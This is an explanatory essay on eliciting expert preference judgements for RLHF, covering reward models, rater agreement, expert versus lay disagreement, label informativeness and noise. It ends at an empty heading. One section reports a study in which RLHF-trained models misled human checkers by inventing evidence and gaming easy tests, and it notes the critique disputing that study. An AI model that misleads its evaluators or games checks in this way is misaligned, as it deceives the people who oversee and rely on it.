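# Eliciting Preference Feedback from Domain Experts for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

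## What is preference feedback, and why ask experts for it?

Preference feedback is a record of which answer, out of two or more, a person judged to be better. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) collect large numbers of these judgements and train the models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Almost any careful person can rate answers to everyday requests, but it is much less clear that they can rate answers about a drug dose or an indemnity clause. By 2026 the companies were hiring large numbers of doctors, lawyers and engineers to do the rating.

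A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which does not by itself make it good at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a model at this stage produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the rights of plant breeders. A model that has been through RLHF and other later training gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

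That later training needs a target, and nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. But people can say which of two explanations is clearer. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert argues that judging is far easier than writing, and that this is why comparisons make such useful data. However, a comparison only shows that one answer is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

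### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the project in unusual detail. OpenAI started with its model GPT-3 and a set of prompts, the requests that users type. It hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to identify harmful text. The contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

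OpenAI then sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts (a model produces a different answer on each try), and a contractor ranked them. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ranking takes much less labour than judging each pair separately, but the pairs are not independent. A rater who misses a serious error in one response out of nine can mislabel as many as eight pairs.

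OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score, instead of text. The score is an estimate of how much raters would like the response.

In the last step the language model, which the literature now calls the policy, wrote fresh answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that chases the score alone will in time find answers that score well and read badly, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters. The algorithm therefore maximised the score minus a penalty for drift:

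score − β × ln(probability of the response under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how heavily the drift counts. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that these preferences were those of their contractors and researchers, not "human values" in any wider sense.

Developers usually have to repeat the cycle of comparing, scoring and training. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, since each family of models has its own tendencies and mistakes. Judgements of an older model's responses are therefore somewhat less useful for training a new one.

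Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It relies on the same assumption about how people choose, so the points below about labels also apply to it.

### What a single label does

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

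P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. As A's lead grows, that chance approaches 100% without reaching it. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance. The model is a simplification because it cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it reduces accuracy, tone, length and safety to one number. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

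To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the label that the rater in fact supplied:

loss = −ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater prefers A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater prefers B.

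Training then adjusts the scores to lower the loss. A label favouring A raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B being preferred. A label favouring B does the reverse, in proportion to 0.73. So if A is the better answer and the rater mistakenly picks B, the label moves the scores the wrong way nearly three times as strongly as a correct label would have moved them the right way. This imbalance grows as the reward model scores the better answer further ahead. At a gap of 4 points, a correct label has almost no effect, while a wrong one has nearly its maximum effect. DPO has the same property, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores.

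Scattered labelling mistakes do limited harm. Suppose a share p of the labels on many similar pairs favour the better answer. Right labels push the two answers' scores apart and wrong labels push them back, and these effects balance when the gap equals ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The gap is about 2.2 if 90% of labels are right, 1 if 73% are, and zero if 50% are. Careless raters make the scores less clear, but collecting more labels can partly compensate.

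Mistakes that raters share don't average out. If 70% of raters favour the worse answer, the reward gap settles at about 0.85 in that answer's favour, and the policy will learn to produce more answers like it. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same sort of rater would only entrench the error.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers have no answer key to mark raters against, so they usually measure how much raters agree with one another. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

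Percent agreement flatters raters when one verdict is much more common than the other. Take two raters who each pass 80% of the answers they see. If they passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass the same answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of answers without reading any of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

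If the two raters agree on 84% of answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. If each had passed only 50% of answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68. For a choice between two responses, with each side winning about half the time, the contractors' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45.

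Where raters give marks on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in the marks that comes from the items themselves:

ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

Rater variance covers the differences between harsh and lenient markers, and error variance covers whatever is left over. Some published versions of the ICC leave out rater variance, which makes the figure higher. An ICC near 1 means that the marks mostly reflect differences between the answers, so the figure depends on the batch of answers as much as on the raters. Suppose rater and error variance together come to 1. On a mixed batch of good and terrible answers, with an item variance of 4, the ICC is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the same raters mark a batch in which every answer is decent, with an item variance of 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2,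 even though they judge just as well. Answers of similar quality are common in RLHF, where the responses to a prompt often come from one model, so a low ICC on such a set is weak evidence against the raters.

A high figure can mislead as well. Raters who all overlook the same fault will agree with one another beautifully.

### Why professional work calls for experts

Some tasks need no human judgement because a program can check the answer. Lambert describes how developers build preference pairs for these tasks automatically, by ranking a correct solution to a maths problem above an incorrect one, or a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", as the prompt required, above a poem that ignores the requirement. A program can seldom check professional work this way. It can confirm that a contract contains a termination clause, but a lawyer has to judge whether the clause protects the client.

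*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of language models on real work from 44 occupations. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average, and some came with more than a dozen reference files. The professionals who wrote them had an average of 14 years' experience. Because the work was so hard to grade automatically, the team relied mainly on blind comparisons, in which people from the same occupation ranked pieces of work that were not labelled as human or model output. Each comparison took over an hour on average. That is much quicker than doing the work, so the old argument that judging is easier than writing still holds, but each comparison takes a lot of an expert's time.

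The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, close to the figure for the InstructGPT contractors. The tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much, but it suggests that experts still disagree after an hour's reading. OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the graders, which agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute.

When no automatic check exists, a person has to judge the answers, and that person should be an expert because anyone else may miss the faults that matter most. For example, a model might give two answers to a question about a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, for a patient whose kidneys are failing. One is warm and well organised but recommends the usual dose, which is dangerous for this patient. The other is terse but lowers the dose. A pharmacist would notice the danger at once, but a lay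 rater can't see it and will reasonably prefer the warmer answer. Other lay raters will make the same mistake for the same reason, so collecting more labels from them won't correct it.

For the CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) interviewed Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades models' answers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Chiao describes her work in similar terms, saying she steps in when an answer strikes her as misleading, alarmist or "not quite safe". This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often a lay rater would have missed the same problems.

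Some faults in professional work can be found without professional expertise. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted graders' reasons for rejecting models' work, the most common reason was failure to follow instructions for three of the four models analyzed, and bad formatting for the other. Some models never supplied a file they had promised, which a careful non-expert could notice. The case for experts is strongest for the parts of the work where a non-expert can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

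By 2025 and 2026, developers and benchmark builders were using experts in several ways. Gold reports that Mercor alone works with tens of thousands of experts, who grade responses against rubrics (lists of criteria) that they draw up after consulting colleagues in their field. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, says that experts also write clinical cases and legal questions hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work in October 2026. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed all 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of models that work with electronic health records, and approved or rejected each proposed edit with a reason. HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026)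 describes, scores models on 525 conversations with clinicians, using criteria that physicians wrote for each case. Unlike the benchmark builders, the developers mostly do not publish their methods, which leaves far more public information about how experts test models than about how their judgements affect training. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all of its human preference data and explained how they collected it.

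## Do experts judge AI answers differently from lay raters?

Experts and lay raters often judge the same answer differently, and in creative writing they have picked opposite winners. The reasons are less clear. An expert may notice a mistake that a lay rater can't see, or may notice the same things but weigh them differently. Experts may also have professional tastes that the people who use the answers may not share. Catching mistakes that lay raters miss is a good reason to pay an expert, but a difference in taste may not be.

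### Emotional support and empathy

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They then scored the answers on three qualities. Soothe means comforting the user, such as by calling a feeling understandable. Reframe means offering another way to see the situation. Endorse means agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who was in the wrong.

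Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme judged 60 of the answers. Ninety-four American adults judged the same 60 and 30 others, with about three raters per answer. The kappas below are weighted, so large disagreements lower them more than small ones.

| Construct | Expert with expert (kappa) | Lay average with expert average (kappa) | Lay rater with lay rater (ICC) | Expert-confirmed cases that the lay majority caught |
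|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 60% |

On Endorse, the lay average matched the expert average about as well as the two experts matched each other. This comparison favors the lay average, because averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their errors, while the expert figure compares two individuals. The expert figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

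The last column is more informative. The lay majority found endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases where both experts did. For comfort, lay raters also erred in the other direction, reporting it in 41% of the cases where both experts found none.

The lay raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend's answers averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, a negligible gap, although the friend's answers endorsed more and reframed less across the full set of posts. Helpfulness ratings like these would teach a reward model almost nothing about endorsement. But the experts didn't rate helpfulness, so the study can't show that they would have preferred the therapist's answers. Chi and colleagues add that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly. They did not measure whether any users were harmed.

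*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined supportive messages written by people rather than models. Three experts and a group of crowdworkers read 200 conversations and answered 21 questions about them. The median kappa between experts was 0.58. The experts agreed well about features that are easy to see in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), but poorly about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29).

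Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert–expert agreement and expert–crowd agreement was only 0.17. It should have been higher if the crowdworkers were applying the experts' standard a little carelessly, because they would have come closest to the experts on the questions that experts found clearest. Crowdworkers may have had a different idea of empathy, or they may have skipped the instructions, which Kumar and colleagues note is common in this kind of work.

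Experts and crowdworkers also agreed little on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that both groups rated. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Experts agreed closely on whether a summary was consistent with its source (0.80) and much less on whether it had picked out the relevant points (0.40). Agreement between experts and crowdworkers was at most 0.25, and it was highest on relevance, where the experts agreed least among themselves.

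### An early comparison on preference pairs

None of those raters labelled preference pairs, the usual data for RLHF. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups who did. Each group judged 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model, on general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, and could pick either answer or call a tie. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and picked opposite answers on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In nearly all the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other preferred one answer.

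The paper's "experts" were well-educated in-house annotators who had been through several rounds of labelling training, not professionals in the subjects of the questions. The external raters came from the general public. The comparison therefore shows more about annotation training than about domain expertise.

Yan and colleagues then tried GPT-4 as a rater on 85 pairs. It matched the in-house group 64% of the time and the external group 44%. The 64% isn't comparable to the external raters' earlier 70% agreement with the in-house group, although the paper compares them, because the 85 pairs were chosen mainly for disagreement between the two human groups. The comparison makes GPT-4 look slightly worse than the external raters at matching the in-house group, but on these pairs it was probably much better.

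Other studies in this literature also use "expert" loosely. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), the experts were two of the paper's authors, and the crowdworkers were deliberately untrained. In four datasets that label whether a text is faithful to its source, the two experts rechecked examples where language models disagreed with the original label. They concluded that the original labels were wrong in 6% to 21% of the sampled examples, depending on the dataset.

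### Opposite winners in creative writing

The clearest reversal is in fiction and literary non-fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the standard graduate training for novelists there. The writers and three AI models from 2024 wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

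When the models worked from a prompt with sample passages, the writers picked the AI passage as the better written in about 27% of comparisons. General readers picked it in about 57%. (The published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, look more dramatic because they divide the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds in the same pairs, which squares the ordinary odds.)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on the writers' choices would on average score the human prose about 1 point above the AI prose, while one trained on the general readers' choices would score it about 0.3 points below. A developer who changed only the raters would therefore get a model that writes differently.

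The disagreement shrank when the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. This time the writers preferred the AI passage in 58% of comparisons and the general readers in 70%. So the writers had disliked something about the prompted version, rather than machine prose in general, and it bothered general readers much less.

The writers were less likely to prefer passages that AI-detection software flagged more strongly. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16% of this effect.

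In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected written explanations from the 28 writers and from 131 lay judges. Lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although long sentences are typical of Wallace's style. The writers discussed the narrator's voice and the characters' inner lives, and they quoted the text more often. They also agreed with one another far more, with kappas on writing quality of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the lay judges. The two papers appear to draw on the same judgements from the same 28 writers, so they count as one piece of evidence about experts.

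Literary prose is very different from contracts or prescriptions. A lawyer and a client may also want different things from a contract, but unlike a paragraph of fiction, a contract clause can fail in court.

### Raters misled by plausible answers

In professional work, the greater worry is an answer that is wrong but convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether training on human approval makes such answers more common. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people check outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check each answer about a passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run the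 code.

After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted on the reading task rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another, and on the programming task it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained reading model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run.

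These widely circulated numbers now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim.

The programming experiment's design also had a weakness, since the reward counted a program as correct if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because raters in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 and 0.63). But this reward directly trains a model to pass two easy tests, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens with a reward model fitted to real preferences.

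Chandna and colleagues criticize the training, so the figures from before RLHF are more reliable. Even then, people judging the reading answers were wrong about 42% of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong 50% of the time. Three minutes with a long passage was not enough, even for practised readers. The GDPval graders described above took over an hour per comparison, so some of the advantage that studies attribute to expertise may come from having more time.

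The experiment had no separate group of domain experts, so it can't show how many of the wrong answers an expert would have caught. It supports the narrower claim that a person's approval is a poor guide to correctness when they lack the time or means to check.

### Three explanations for the gap

A simple model helps to keep the explanations apart. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat a reader's verdict on a text as a weighted sum:

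verdict = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … 

Each x is the amount of some quality in the text, such as clarity, and each w is how much the reader cares about that quality. A rater who overlooks an error misjudges x, while a rater with different priorities has a different w. Professional taste also changes w, but in a way that doesn't affect how well the answer serves its user.

Suppose answer A to a medical question deserves 8 for warmth and 2 for accuracy, and answer B deserves 4 for warmth and 9 for accuracy. An expert who weights the two equally scores A at 10 and B at 13, and picks B. A lay rater who uses the same weights but can't judge accuracy, and assumes both answers deserve 6 for it, scores A at 14 and B at 10, and picks A. A second lay rater judges accuracy correctly but gives warmth three times the weight of accuracy. This rater scores A at 26 and B at 21, and also picks A.

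The two lay raters give the same label for different reasons. A developer could tell them apart by pointing out the medical error and asking again. The rater who had missed it would switch to B, and the other would stay with A. None of the studies above did this, so they offer only indirect evidence of raters' reasons.

The emotional-support study gives the best evidence that experts detect more than lay raters. It asked lay raters directly whether each reply agreed with the user's view of events, so their priorities shouldn't have affected their answers, yet they still missed 12 of 30 cases. However, the study judged their answers against the agreement of two experts, not an independent fact. The SummEval figures on consistency also fit the explanation that experts detect more.

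The writing studies suggest that experts and lay readers give different weight to the same features. The judge who complained about the Wallace imitation had noticed the long sentences and disliked them. Marco and colleagues looked for such differences on a larger scale, using 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five existing datasets. For each reader, they fitted a statistical model that predicted which of two stories the reader would prefer, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions. Most lay readers were in a group that gave heavy weight to sentence structure and readability. Most critics and professional writers were in another, which gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and emotional tone. Literature students were spread across both. However, the critics and lay readers had mostly read different stories and used different rating scales, so some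 of the grouping may reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the readers.

Preference data alone can't distinguish a sound professional priority from a shared taste, because both appear as the same weights. High agreement among experts doesn't settle the question. The 28 writers may have agreed because they could all recognise good prose, or because they had come through similar programmes. Settling it requires an outcome that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as whether patients took the right dose or whether a contract held up in a dispute.

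### When the user's preference is the right target

When experts and users differ in taste, developers should usually follow the users. A company whose model writes light fiction for general readers has little reason to train it on the preferences of MFA graduates, because readers can tell whether they enjoy a story, and a poorly written one doesn't harm anyone else.

A hidden error is different. A patient who prefers the friendlier of two answers would change her mind if she knew it gave the wrong dose, so the pharmacist's judgement is the better guide to what she herself wants. The professional standard should also take priority when a mistake would harm someone else, such as the other driver in an insurance claim.

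Emotional support is a hard case because some users will want to hear that they were right even after a therapist explains the drawbacks, and the ex-partner or colleague they are complaining about has no say in how the AI responds. A therapist's judgement deserves considerable weight, but evidence that telling users they were right does harm is still limited.

Most professional answers have some qualities that experts judge better and others that lay readers judge better. With a letter of legal advice, a lawyer can better judge whether it is correct, and a client whether it is understandable. If the lawyer's overall preference decides every label, the model may learn to write letters that only lawyers can follow. This is much less of a problem when the user is also a lawyer.

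Lay raters are also an imperfect stand-in for users. The adults in the emotional-support study were paid to read about strangers' troubles, and a person in distress might have judged the same replies differently.

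## What makes an expert's judgement informative?

An expert's judgement is informative to the extent that it reduces a developer's uncertainty about which of two answers is better. Information theory offers a way to measure this reduction, which ranges from none if the rater guesses to complete if the rater is always right. Most experts fall somewhere in between. The calculation is easy for one rater and one pair of answers, but it gets harder when several raters tend to miss the same problems, or when two answers are so close that the choice is a matter of taste.

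### How much a single label can tell

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one outcome of a yes-or-no question has probability p and the other has 1 − p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when p is 50%, and falls to 0 as p approaches 100%.

Suppose a developer has no idea which of two answers is better, and a rater picks the better one with probability p, whichever it is. The developer starts with one bit of uncertainty and still has H(p) bits after seeing the label, so the label provides 1 − H(p) bits of information.

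| Rater's accuracy | Information per label (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

Raising a rater's accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the errors and nearly doubles the information in each judgement. These figures are upper limits, because developers often have some idea of the answer beforehand. If they are 90% sure that A is better, only 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and even a perfect rater can't provide more information than that on average.

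Accuracy varies widely among real raters. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates on comparisons ranged from 12% to 37%. By the formula above, a label from the most accurate person carried about 0.47 bits, nearly ten times the roughly 0.05 bits from the least accurate.

### Several raters, and the mistakes they share

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Their majority is therefore right on 89.6% of pairs, about as good as a single rater who is right 90% of the time.

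The vote count is worth keeping as well as the winner. The favoured answer has a 98.5% chance of being better after a unanimous vote, but only an 80% chance after a two-to-one split, the same as after a single vote. The full count carries 0.59 bits of information per pair, compared with 0.52 for the majority label alone.

All of this assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 15% of pairs contain a fault that none of the three raters can see, so they all pick the wrong answer. To be right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on about 94% of the remaining pairs. Their majority vote is then right on only 84% of all pairs, and even a panel of a thousand such raters could not exceed 85%. A single rater who can see these faults and is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than either panel.

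Experts in the same profession have shared blind spots because they learn from the same textbooks and often from one another. Asking three cardiologists from one hospital may therefore provide little more information than asking one.

Weighting votes helps when raters differ in accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 80% and 0.4 at 60%. A 90% rater should therefore outvote an 80% and a 60% rater together, but not two 80% raters.

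Developers seldom know these accuracies. Chhan and colleagues estimated them from the pattern of agreement, giving more influence to raters who tended to agree with the others. They tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters comparing the movements of simulated robots. It usually produced better labels than a plain majority vote, especially when the raters' error rates differed widely. But the method assumes that raters make independent mistakes and that most of them have the right idea of good behaviour. If most raters miss the same fault, the one pharmacist who notices it will seem unreliable and lose influence.

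### Which pairs are worth most

The choice of response pairs matters as much as the choice of rater. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label gives P(1 − P) of Fisher information about the gap between the two responses' scores, where P is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. After n labels of the same pair, the typical error in the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nP(1 − P)).

| True score gap | P | P(1 − P) | Typical error after 100 labels |
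|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 |

One label on an evenly matched pair gives about as much information as 14 labels on a pair with a gap of 4. Raters almost always choose the better answer when the gap is large, so their choices reveal little about whether the gap is 4 or 5. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

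The two formulas treat a label that could go either way differently because they measure different things. The first, 1 − H(p), measures how much a label reveals about which answer is better, so it gives such a label no value. P(1 − P) is highest for the same label because it measures how much the label reveals about the size of the gap between the answers. A hundred evenly split labels are good evidence that the gap is close to zero, but an expert's time is usually too valuable to use for establishing that two answers are equally good.

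A formula from robotics helps to reconcile them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied how a robot should choose questions to learn what its user wants. They measured the value of a question as:

information gained = learner's uncertainty about the answer − rater's own uncertainty about the answer

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities neatly in half, but no user could tell the two speeds apart. A popular earlier method considered only how well a question would split the possibilities, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that it would rate a choice between two identical options as ideal. With their own formula, the robot learned faster in simulations, and people in a user study found its questions easier.

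A reward model may give two answers equal scores because they are equally good, or because it hasn't learned to recognise the difference between them. Suppose it gives equal scores to two answers about a kidney patient's drug dose, but a pharmacist is 95% sure which is safe. The model's uncertainty is 1 bit and the pharmacist's is 0.29 bits, so the pharmacist's label provides 0.71 bits of information. If both doses are safe and the answers differ only in paragraph order, the pharmacist's uncertainty is also 1 bit and the label provides no information. The best pairs to show an expert are therefore those that the reward model scores about equally but for which the expert has a clear preference.

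Shen and colleagues add that the two responses should differ in substance. Their formula multiplies P(1 − P) by a term that grows with the difference between the responses' features, the numbers the reward model uses to represent a text. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from three open language models. The two methods that used the full formula did best and were more reliable than choosing the closest pairs. However, an existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiments can't show how human raters would cope with the chosen pairs.

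When two answers are close in overall quality, people choose between them according to their own priorities. Suppose answer A deserves 8 for brevity and 6 for thoroughness, and answer B deserves 6 and 8. A lawyer who gives brevity 60% of the weight scores A at 7.2 and B at 6.8, and picks A. A colleague who gives thoroughness 60% picks B. Their labels show only which criterion each lawyer values more. If one answer deserved 8 on both criteria and the other deserved 5 on both, they would agree whatever their weights.

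Such labels are useful if the developer wants to know how lawyers weigh brevity against thoroughness, but they need to come from several lawyers. If one lawyer labels all the close pairs, the reward model will learn that lawyer's habits as if they were the profession's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, by Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), finds that physicians disagree mainly about borderline answers. *SoliReward* (2025), which studies AI-generated video, argues that making raters choose a winner adds to the problem because they must break ties on subjective grounds.

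### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Disagreements of this sort are one example of what Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. They divide it into three kinds, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates from different professions:

- Level noise is a difference in raters' averages. Some judges give harsher sentences than others for bank robbery across the board.
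- Pattern noise is a difference in how raters react to particular cases. Two insurance underwriters may be equally strict on average and still price the same policy very differently.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person. A radiologist may read the same mammogram differently on different days.

Together they can outweigh what the rater is supposed to judge. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony said that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance, and that the rest is noise.

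Asking experts to compare answers instead of scoring them removes level noise, because a harsh marker who takes two points off every answer still prefers the same one. Pattern noise remains. For example, a doctor who is unusually bothered by a missing bleeding warning will mark down only the answers that lack one, which can change which answer they prefer.

The best way to reduce noise depends on its type. Suppose level, pattern and occasion noise add 1, 2 and 1 to the variance of a doctor's ratings, for a total of 4. Averaging four ratings of the same case from one doctor reduces only the occasion noise, which lowers the variance to 3.25. Averaging one rating from each of four doctors reduces all three types and lowers the variance to 1, provided that the doctors' errors are uncorrelated.

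There is little direct evidence on how noise in medicine divides into different kinds. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the research, found 14 relevant studies among over 2,000 search results. None discussed noise by name, so the reviewers had to infer which kind each had observed.

### When experience produces expertise

A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions: the environment must provide reliable cues, and the professional must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

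Two conditions make an expert's judgement informative. The first is a regular environment, with reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen. The second is a chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

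Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he was infecting them himself.

The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions along similar lines in 1992. As Kahneman and Klein summarise his review, he found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that separated the two groups.

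Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both the professions where experts perform well and those where they perform poorly. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

Experts' judgements of AI answers are probably more reliable on matters where they have had feedback. Those matters are only part of a profession's work, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject a whole profession as raters. An emergency physician often learns within hours whether a patient had a heart attack, but may never hear how that patient did a year later. A contracts lawyer quickly finds out whether the other side will accept an indemnity clause, but may never see a court interpret one. Grading a model's answers is also a new task for most experts,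 and they rarely find out whether their grades were right.

Testing experts is a better way to judge their accuracy than relying on their confidence or seniority. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. They also note that people stop improving if their work no longer challenges them. An expert with twenty years of routine cases may therefore be little better than one with five.

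### Why consistency is not enough

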